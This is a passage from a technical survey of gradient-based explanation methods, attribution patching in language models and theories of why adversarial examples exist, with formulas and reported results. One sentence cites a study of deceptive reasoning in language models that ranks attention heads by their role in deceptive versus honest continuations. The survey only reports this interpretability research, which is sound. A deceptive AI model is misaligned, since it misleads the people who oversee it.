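The vectors also showed that epoxides raise the predicted probability in most compounds but not in steroids, where the gradient for epoxides was just below zero. Researchers had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides. A single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden this exception.

This is good evidence that gradients can recover something a model has learned, but the conditions were favourable. Each input value was the count of a named substructure, whereas a single pixel has no such meaning by itself. The team had also rescaled the counts by their variance, which made the derivatives comparable.

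Some classifiers output only a label, which has no useful derivative. For these, Baehrens and colleagues built a smooth approximation that weights nearby training points by their distance and the label the classifier gives them, then differentiated it. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the approximation disagreed with the original on 2% of the test images. As the team point out, two classifiers that agree on all the labels get identical explanations this way, even if they reach those labels differently.

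They also warned that the gradient is uninformative in some places. Suppose one class forms a cluster between two clusters of the other class, one to its left and one to its right. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though horizontal position alone determines the class. The second derivatives still show that horizontal movement matters. If the probability is flat around the input, the second derivatives are zero as well, and no local method can give an explanation.

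Far from the training data, explanation vectors can point in a misleading direction. A Gaussian process classifier returns to a probability of 0.5 where it has no data, so at the edge of a region that it labels negative, the probability of the positive class rises as the input moves away from all the examples. The explanation vector can then point away from the positive class. The vectors there are very short, so the team did not think this would prevent anyone from identifying the most influential input values.

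Flat regions are common in neural networks because the probability gradient, like the loss gradient, shrinks when the network is confident. With two classes and p = 0.999, the probability gradient is about a thousandth of the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

### Saliency maps for photographs

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, differentiated the logit instead. They explained this choice when describing a second technique, which starts from a blank image and changes it to maximise f(x) − λ‖x‖₂², where f is the logit of a chosen class. A class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, and maximising the probability produced pictures in which the class was less visible. The second technique resembles the attack by Szegedy's team, but it doesn't have to stay close to an original photograph.

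They motivated the saliency map with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here, they argued, the size of wᵢ defines the importance of pixel i. For a deep network they used the first-order approximation near the given image, also called a Taylor expansion, in which the derivatives take the place of the weights. So the procedure is to run the network on the photograph, choose a class, and propagate the derivative of its logit back to the pixels. Each pixel has three colour values and so three derivatives, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

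M(pixel) = max over red, green and blue of |∂f/∂x|

For the maps they published, the team averaged the results from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

In the linear example, a pixel's importance can be measured by its sensitivity wᵢ or its contribution wᵢxᵢ, and the two can rank the pixels in opposite orders. Simonyan's team chose sensitivity and described the map as marking the pixels where the smallest change affects the score most. They expected those pixels to lie on the object, which is a prediction about what networks learn and does not follow from the calculus.

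"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" reports a test of saliency maps in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where an entry names up to five classes and draws a box around the object for each. The network had been trained only on class labels, not boxes. From each saliency map, the researchers took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background's. GraphCut, a standard segmentation program, used these colours to separate the object from the background, and the researchers drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object.

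The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with boxes. The team's own entry from the year before, an older kind of system also trained with boxes, had scored 50.0%. Part of the 46.4% comes from naming the wrong classes, since the network's five best guesses missed the true class on 17.7% of the challenge's validation images. If that rate also held for the test images, the box was good enough in about 65% of the cases where the true class was among the five guesses.

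This result shows that the logit tends to be more sensitive to pixels on the object than to pixels elsewhere, since otherwise the segmentation would usually have started from the wrong colours. The team added the colour step because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. They reported no comparison with a simpler starting point, such as the centre of the picture, so the result doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the map.

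The result also does not show which properties of the object the network uses. Sensitive pixels on a dog's head are consistent with a network that recognises ears or one that recognises the texture of fur. And if a network recognised cars by the highway behind them, a faithful map would highlight the road and get a bad localisation score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* has a real example, a photograph of a butterfly in which the leaf also received high scores, perhaps because the leaf helped the network. A localisation score depends on both the network and the explanation method, so a bad score does not show which is responsible.

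### Multiplying by the input

Anyone who wants contributions rather than sensitivities can multiply each derivative by its input value:

gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe the product of each input and its derivative as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if that input were set to zero. They found that multiplying by the input made maps of photographs much clearer. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a method that passes the output score backwards through the layers in proportion to each unit's share. The paper also shows that this method gives the same result in networks with piecewise linear units, if the shares include the constant (bias) that each unit adds to its inputs.

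Multiplying the gradient by the input gives clearer pictures, but they can be misleading. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a sharp edge between black and white in the photograph can appear in the product even if the gradient has no such edge. A pixel with the value 0 also always gets a score of 0, so if black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, however well the network recognises it.

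### Saturation and integrated gradients

Both the gradient and gradient times input fail when the output has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. For the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, both give 0, although raising the input from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1.

Shrikumar's team compared gradient times input with their own method, DeepLIFT, on a network trained to classify DNA sequences. A sequence belonged to the positive class if it contained both the pattern GATA and the pattern CAGATG. In their published example, gradient times input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT found both patterns. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes these differences backwards through the network instead of derivatives.

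*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function, because the result depends on how the network arranges the calculation. True gradients don't have this problem. The paper's alternative, integrated gradients, uses true gradients, but takes them at many points between a baseline x′ and the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

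With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the saturated function has a derivative of 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half, so the average derivative is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees that the scores of all the input values always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness. In practice, a program averages the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line and checks that the scores add up to the difference in output.

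If a network has only ReLU and max-pooling units and no biases, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero equals gradient times input. Dimming the image in such a network scales every logit by the same factor, so the gradient stays the same from the original image down to black. The example function can saturate only because it contains constants.

Like any contribution, the scores depend on the baseline. With the input still at 2, a baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and a baseline of 1.5 gives 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output near zero, such as a black image. An output near zero is not enough, because a tiny perturbation to a photograph of a microscope can produce an adversarial image whose output for "elephant" is zero. Attributions measured from that image could include artefacts of the perturbation.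 A black baseline always gives black pixels a score of zero, because they do not differ from it, which is the drawback Smilkov's team described.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, outputs 1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and 0 at a baseline where both are zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ the whole score of 1 and x₂ nothing, because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight line between those points. The Shapley–Shubik value from economics, which is also complete, gives each input 0.5, because it averages over all orders in which the inputs could be switched from the baseline to their actual values. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". The output depends on the two inputs jointly, and one number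 per input can't express that. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared, including integrated gradients, can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs unless the network behaves linearly.

Integrated gradients has helped to find faults in networks. In a network for predicting the activity of molecules, the method gave identical scores to atoms of the same type that were bonded to different neighbours. When the researchers examined the design, they found that the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type had to contribute identically whatever their neighbours. The design therefore confirmed what the scores suggested, and a plausible picture of a photograph's important pixels cannot provide that kind of confirmation.

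### Averaging over noise

Raw gradient maps of photographs have bright pixels scattered over the object and the background. Those pixels may matter to the network, but Smilkov and colleagues suggest another explanation: the derivatives fluctuate so sharply with small changes to the image that their values for any one image mean little. They gradually added a small random perturbation, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and recorded the derivatives for one pixel at each step. The first and last images look the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the pixel's derivatives changed a great deal relative to the largest derivative in the image.

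Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds noise to the image n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)]

Each ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The team found that σ between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

With enough samples, a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of a different function, the average logit over noisy copies of the image. It therefore shows which pixels the network is sensitive to on average in a neighbourhood of the image. A smooth map doesn't show that the network is stable at the original image, because the noise is 15 to 30 times the average per-pixel distortion in the adversarial examples with which Szegedy's team fooled AlexNet. SmoothGrad doesn't remove the saturation problem either. For the example function at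 x = 2, with σ = 0.5, only about 2% of the noisy inputs fall on the sloping part, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.02.

The SmoothGrad team judged the maps by eye because they had no correct map to compare them with. In a sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They conceded that the sharpening might have other causes, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. Averaging would make the maps look cleaner even if the speckle reflected something real, so the cleaner look doesn't show whether it did.

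A map's appearance also depends on how the program draws it. A few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, and the map can come out almost entirely black unless the program caps those values, for example at the 99th percentile. For ImageNet photographs, the team preferred absolute values because the sign depends on the scene. Derivatives are positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one. For MNIST, where the digits are always white, the sign carries useful information.

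### Guided backpropagation

The sharpest maps in that comparison came from a method that doesn't compute a gradient. When the backward pass reaches a ReLU unit, it carries a signal R, the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's own output. Let x be the unit's input during the forward pass. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out three rules for what to pass on:

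| Method | Signal passed back through a ReLU |
|---|---|
| True gradient | R if x > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvnet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if x > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

The deconvnet rule comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who wanted to map a unit's activation back to the pattern in the picture that caused it. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, Zeiler and Fergus kept the reconstructed values non-negative too. Simonyan and colleagues showed that, apart from this step, the deconvnet performs the same calculation as the gradient, at least in convolutional and max-pooling layers.

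In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the rules of ordinary backpropagation and the deconvnet by passing a signal back through a ReLU only where both the forward input and the backward signal are positive. For the higher layers of their network without max pooling, the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure, while guided backpropagation produced clear images. They acknowledged that the method does not compute a true gradient.

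Guided backpropagation can give a result far from the derivative. As an invented example, let the score be 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x) at x = 1, with each ReLU computed by a separate unit. The score falls as x rises, so its derivative is −1. In the backward pass, the two units receive signals of 2 and −3. Guided backpropagation keeps the 2 and discards the −3 because it is negative, so it gives +2.

Guided backpropagation keeps only the part of the network's response that pushes the score up at every ReLU between the score and the pixels. This can be useful for seeing which pattern excites a unit, which is what Springenberg's team designed it for. It is less suitable for explaining why a network chose one class over another, because it discards much of the evidence against a class before it reaches the pixels. When Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for two objects in the same photograph, guided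 backpropagation distinguished the two classes least of the methods they tested.

### The same estimate inside language models

Researchers now also apply the first-order estimate to the internal parts of language models, usually to find a circuit, a small set of components that carries out a task. These components are typically attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the neurons in the layers between them.

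The exact test is activation patching. Take a prompt such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Anna", and a second version with the names changed so that the answer is different. Run the model on both and store all the activations. Then run it again on the first prompt, replace the activation a of one component with its activation from the second prompt, a + δ, and let the later layers recompute. With M for a score such as the logit of "Anna" minus that of "Tom", the component's effect is

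Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Every component needs its own run. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing them all takes 1,024 runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching replaces these runs with the estimate

Δ ≈ δ · ∇ₐM

where ∇ₐM is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once. The formula is gradient times input with a baseline, applied to a hidden layer, and the second prompt supplies the baseline.

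*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the method as a standard tool for automated circuit discovery and large-scale circuit tracing. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of deceptive reasoning, uses it to rank attention heads by the estimated effect of replacing their activations in a deceptive continuation with those from an honest one.

Unlike a saliency map, the estimate can be compared with an exact answer. Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors, and divided by the range of the true effects. The percentages below are the results for three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, continuing a year with a larger number, and recalling a fact.

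| Model | Names | Years | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

The error is largest for facts in every model tested on them, and it is no smaller in larger models. The tasks are not strictly comparable, because the second prompt swaps the names in the names task but replaces one word with a random one in the years and facts tasks.

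Attribution patching can rank heads well even when it badly misestimates the size of their effects. For the names task in GPT-2, it found 95% of the 20 most important heads. But it estimated one head's effect at less than a quarter of the true value and ranked it 27th instead of 7th, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 would have missed it.

The errors arise because the score doesn't change linearly as the activation moves from a to a + δ. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature comes from how the later layers respond. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the second derivative of the whole network, applied in five steps, reduced the error from 18% to 3% for names in GPT-2, but only from 53% to 49% for facts in Llama-3.1-8B.

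Integrated gradients averages gradients along the path between two activations. Its estimate should approach the exact effect of replacing one activation with the other as the number of steps increases, but with ten steps the error for facts in Gemma-2-2B was still 41%. Either the score changes very unevenly between the two activations, or the gradient and the replacement measure slightly different things.

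Saturation is a problem here too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that when the gradient at the original activation is near zero, the estimate is small however much the component matters, so it uses integrated gradients instead. Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations, was another suspected source of error. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 and briefly retrained the model, but the estimates became no more accurate. *RelP* (2025) replaced the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation, which brought the estimates closer to the results of activation patching, especially for the outputs of whole layers.

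Attribution patching's estimates can also fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one of them, π₀.₅, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. Changing the direction named in an instruction had the largest positive estimated effect of all the changes tested, but its true effect was negative.

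Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the same components tend to have similar errors on different prompts, so averaging over many prompts does not fully remove the errors. They also found that many errors within one prompt have the same sign. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The team therefore measured a small sample exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Corrections learned from earlier prompts were riskier. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% for facts, but raised it by 52% for names in one model.

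With language models, researchers can replace a component's activation and check whether the derivative predicted the effect. Saliency maps came into use without such a check. Treating a saliency map as an explanation assumes that pixels with larger-magnitude derivatives are more relevant to the prediction. The Taylor expansion describes only how the logit responds to small changes to the image, so it does not justify this assumption.

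## Why tiny changes are enough: theories and their tests

Szegedy's team fooled every network they attacked, but could only guess why such small changes were enough. The reason determines whether an attack exposes patterns that a network learned from the data or only a side effect of how people build networks.

### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

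For a linear score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the input gradient is simply the list of weights, so the worst perturbation that changes each input value by at most ε raises the score by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight. For an MNIST digit with n = 784, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the rise is about 3.9. If the score is the log-odds of a two-class classifier, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, a shift of 3.9 can turn a probability of 95% into 27%.

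An 8-bit image file discards differences in brightness smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to them. A linear classifier does respond, because its score adds up hundreds of individually negligible changes. Deep networks are also close to linear by design. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to work mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve to make training easier.

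Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear functions to work on deep networks. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the input gradient of the loss. The method needs one backward pass and no search. For logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, it gives the exact worst case under an L-infinity budget. When such a classifier was tested on telling 3s from 7s, an ε of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. The table shows results for other classifiers. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, and an RBF (radial basis function) network gives a class a high probability only near a learned centre point.

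| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF network is the least linear of the four, and its confidence is close to zero when it makes a mistake. But RBF units generalise poorly, and the deeper versions the team trained had high training error.

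These MNIST perturbations are not tiny. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 norm of 7, about four times that of the perturbations Szegedy's search found. People can still read the digits because nearly all the pixels are black or white. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, classified a photograph.

The logistic regression result also shows that judging perturbations by eye can be misleading, since a perturbation can look like noise even when it comes from weights that classify images well. The worst perturbation there is the sign of each weight, and Goodfellow's team note that a person would not connect the resulting pattern with 3s and 7s. Yet the weights came from training on 3s and 7s, and they classify 98.4% of the images correctly. One reason for the mismatch is that taking the sign discards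 the sizes of the weights, so a pixel with a weight of 0.0001 changes as much as a pixel with a weight of 0.5.

### Does the linear estimate hold, and does it grow with image size?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the linear explanation does not easily explain why iterative attacks succeed. The standard iterative attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. If the loss were linear throughout the budget, the first gradient would already give the best perturbation, and further steps would not improve it.

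The strength of this objection depends on the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and attacked them using projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. The attack's success rate tracked the average size of the loss gradient almost exactly, whichever training method they had used. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is about six times as large (8/255, or 3.1%), and a linear estimate that is good at the smaller budget can be poor at this one.

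In the formula εmn, vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of pixels n only if the average weight m stays the same, so higher resolution doesn't force a classifier to be more vulnerable. Suppose someone enlarges an image by replacing each pixel with four copies. A linear classifier could divide every weight by four and give the same score as before. The worst perturbation would also have the same effect, since there would be four times as many weights, each a quarter as large.

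In practice, engineers choose random starting weights whose typical size m is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. The product εmn therefore still grows as √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs at the start of training in a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of their architecture. The L1 norm of the loss gradient grows as the square root of the number of input values, while its L2 norm stays the same.

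The proof assumes random weights, so the team tested trained networks separately. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of weights on each size. After training, the L1 norm still grew linearly with the square root of the input dimension, which increases eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. Accuracy was the same at every size. Strong adversarial training removed the norm's dependence on size.

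Copied pixels contain no new information about cats or ships, so additional features in the data can't have made the networks for larger images more sensitive. At least part of a trained network's sensitivity therefore comes from how engineers set up the weights, and training does little to change it.

### Networks that have learned nothing

If starting weights are responsible for some of the sensitivity, untrained networks should have adversarial examples too. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that they do, for networks with random weights, layers that are each much narrower than the one before, and a single output whose sign is the predicted class. For most choices of weights and most inputs x, following the gradient flips the sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input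 values.

The linear case shows where √d comes from. Let the score be w·x, where x has length √d, as it does when its entries have a typical size of 1, and w is a random vector of length 1. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so w·x is typically about 1 rather than √d. The gradient of the score is w, which has length 1, so a step of length about 1 along w, in the direction that moves the score toward zero, reverses its sign. For an MNIST-sized input (d = 784), x has length 28 and the perturbation has length about 1.

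A ReLU network is not linear, so the proofs must also show that the gradient hardly changes over the length of the perturbation. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved this for random two-layer networks with more hidden units than inputs. These networks are almost linear over distances much shorter than the input itself, so one gradient step is enough. They also point out that for ReLU networks of this kind, the same direction works for different inputs. This direction is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. So even a perturbation that fools a network on many images need not correspond to anything the network has learned.

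Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. But the distance within which an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist grows exponentially with the number of layers. A random network whose depth grows as a power of the input dimension computes an almost constant function, so it has no adversarial examples.

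These networks are untrained, and the inputs need not come from any particular dataset. High sensitivity in some direction and the ease of finding that direction by gradient search are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of learned features.

These theorems about random networks don't prove that trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason. The theorems depend on the output being small compared with the length of the input, but training raises the margins on the data. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks with two to eight layers, trained to separate even digits from odd ones. With the images scaled to a length of 28, a gradient search changed the classification of most of 1,000 examples by moving them only a few units. The theory predicts changes of this size for random networks,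 but a theory based on learned features could also fit the result.

### Directions that the data leave free

Training might also preserve sensitivity because the data give it no reason to do otherwise. Suppose every example has two input values, a and b, and b is always 0. The functions

f = a and f = a + 50b

agree on every example, in the training set and the test set alike. But increasing b by 0.02 leaves the first function unchanged and adds 1 to the second. No measurement of accuracy on such data can distinguish them, but an attack finds the slope of 50 at once.

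Ordinary gradient descent does not remove the slope. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on b is the derivative of the loss with respect to f, multiplied by b. Since b is 0 in every example, the product is 0 and the weight keeps its starting value. The same applies to the first layer of a fully connected network. The gradient for each unit's weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so gradient descent can change those weights only by combinations of the training inputs. In directions orthogonal to all the training inputs, the weights keep their random starting values. Weight decay would shrink these random components, and smaller starting weights would make them less of a problem.

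A slope of 50 on a single input value would be unusual, but small slopes in many free directions have the same effect. With 2,500 unused input values, each with a slope of 1 or −1, the gradient has an L2 norm of 50. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.02 again changes the output by 1, although each of these values changes by only 0.0004.

In real images, the data vary at least slightly along most directions, but where they vary little, training corrects the slope slowly. In linear regression with squared error and uncorrelated inputs, the error in each weight shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance of its input. Suppose a has variance 1, b has variance 0.0001, and each training step removes 10% of the remaining error in the weight on a. After 1,000 steps, that error is practically zero, but training has removed only about 1% of the error in the weight on b. Salvatore and colleagues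 cite a related geometric account by Tanay and Griffin (2016), in which the border between classes tilts so that it lies close to the data along directions of low variance.

In line with this explanation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, loss gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, and that this gap increased with the input dimension. They suggest that away from the training points, networks may return to the gradient properties they had before training.

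Free directions cannot explain every adversarial example. Salvatore's team note that Stutz and colleagues found some that stay on the data manifold. A low-variance direction can also be useful for classification. If b is tiny but its sign always matches the correct class, training can give it a large weight because doing so lowers the loss, and the resulting slope is learned. An attack exploits learned and leftover slopes in the same way.

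### Features that share directions

The explanations so far concern input values, but other researchers look for the cause in the hidden layers. Many interpretability researchers assume that a network represents a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. It works well when few features are present at once, but it causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates those whose directions overlap with its own.

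Suppose a layer represents 100 features in 20 units, using evenly spread directions of length 1. The squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5, so the typical overlap with another feature is about 0.2. If an attacker activates each of the other 99 features by only 0.01, with the sign that raises the reading for the chosen feature, that reading rises by up to 0.2. This is the same sum as εmn, with overlaps in place of weights. If the attack is instead limited in L2 norm, superposition increases the largest possible change in the reading by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

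Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them through a ReLU layer. The features are known because they are the inputs. The network represents more features when each one appears less often in the data. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present from always to 10% of the time, and searched for the perturbations that most increased the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

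Gorton and Lewis also reversed the experiment by training networks adversarially, which reduced both vulnerability and measured superposition. In a pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference was half as large in the robust one. However, their measure of superposition assumes that every represented feature has a direction of length about 1. It adds up the squares of the weights and divides by the number of hidden units, so it would also fall if adversarial training only shortened the directions and left the angles between them unchanged. Gorton and Lewis observe that the robust and standard networks have strikingly similar geometries, and that the robust ones resist attacks better than their level of superposition would predict.

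For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, in one standard and several robust versions. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks at the same number of active features, and they take this as a sign of less superposition. But activations confined to a few directions are also easier to reconstruct, and squeezing features into fewer directions should increase interference.

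In the last stage of the standard network, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many features slightly. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The comparison did not include images with random noise of the same size, which might also activate extra features.

Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, partly got around this by inserting a narrow layer just before a classifier's output. Each class's logit is the dot product of the layer's activations and that class's weight vector. With ten classes and two units in the layer, the ten weight vectors must overlap heavily.

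The first experiment used an artificial task in which the input contains amounts of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The correct class can be computed after any perturbation, so an attack counted as successful only if it changed the prediction but not the correct class. Attacks succeeded when the hidden layer had fewer units than there were classes, but 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when it had as many units as classes. This is the strongest evidence that superposition alone can create adversarial examples, though the task contains no irrelevant input values that could leave free directions.

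In a second result, the attacks matched the theoretically best perturbation with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because for a linear network the formula for that perturbation is the input gradient of the margin. An attack that follows the gradient should find it whether or not the network has superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, to test whether the overlaps between class vectors predict which other logits an attack raises or lowers. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 with two units to 0.16 with ten. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 89.3%, so the networks differed in more than superposition. Attacks still succeeded with ten units for ten classes, either because features overlapped in earlier layers or because something other than superposition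 made the attacks possible. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

If superposition is the main cause, adversarial sensitivity shows how a network packs its features. An adversarial perturbation would then activate features that the network uses, but in a combination that natural images never produce. The perturbation's appearance would therefore be weak evidence of what the network normally relies on to recognise the class.

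### How much of image space a class covers

Salvatore and colleagues define a class's perceptual manifold as all inputs for which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. If this region extends through most of image space, any photograph is likely to be close to it.

To sample the region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until it passes the threshold. They then measure how widely the samples spread, using the participation ratio:

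(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. Equal variance in three directions gives a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values. For a standard network with 94.8% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. Another estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, was about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower figures, with participation ratios as low as about 250.

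The figure of 3,060 comes from one standard network and depends heavily on the starting points. Uniform noise has equal variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If a network needs only a slight change to classify noise confidently as a cat, the final samples are still almost pure noise, and the ratio stays close to 3,072. Slightly changed photographs of other classes would probably give a ratio close to that of the original photographs. Salvatore's team repeated the search from photographs, but to compare distances. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise, and the two sets of distances were strongly correlated across networks.

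The participation ratio describes how a particular set of samples spreads, not the dimension of the region. Strictly, the region has all 3,072 dimensions for any network, robust or not, because a small enough change in any direction keeps the probability above 0.9. The set of images that people would call cats also has full dimension in this sense.

The noise images still show that the network confidently places some inputs in a class that no person would choose. Goodfellow's team had already found in 2014 that their maxout network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of random noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A linear softmax classifier did so for 59.8%. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Salvatore and colleagues measured about the same participation ratio for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. So the ratio can be high even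 when the network has learned nothing about the concept.

The team's mathematical argument that a large region could cause adversarial vulnerability uses ellipsoids placed at random in the space of CIFAR-10 images. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid is low-dimensional to about 50 when it has full dimension. This explains why a region of higher dimension is closer, but it doesn't show that the region is close enough for an attack. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and the largest perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 has a length of only 1.7.

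Smaller slopes may be a simpler explanation for the correlation across the 18 networks. Training that flattens a network's slopes makes attacks harder. It also makes the search from noise travel further before reaching high confidence, so the samples lose more of their noise and the participation ratio falls. If this is the explanation, lowering the ratio by some other method might not make a network robust. A moderately robust network can still have very widely spread regions. One of the 18 classified 43% of test images correctly under attack, with participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

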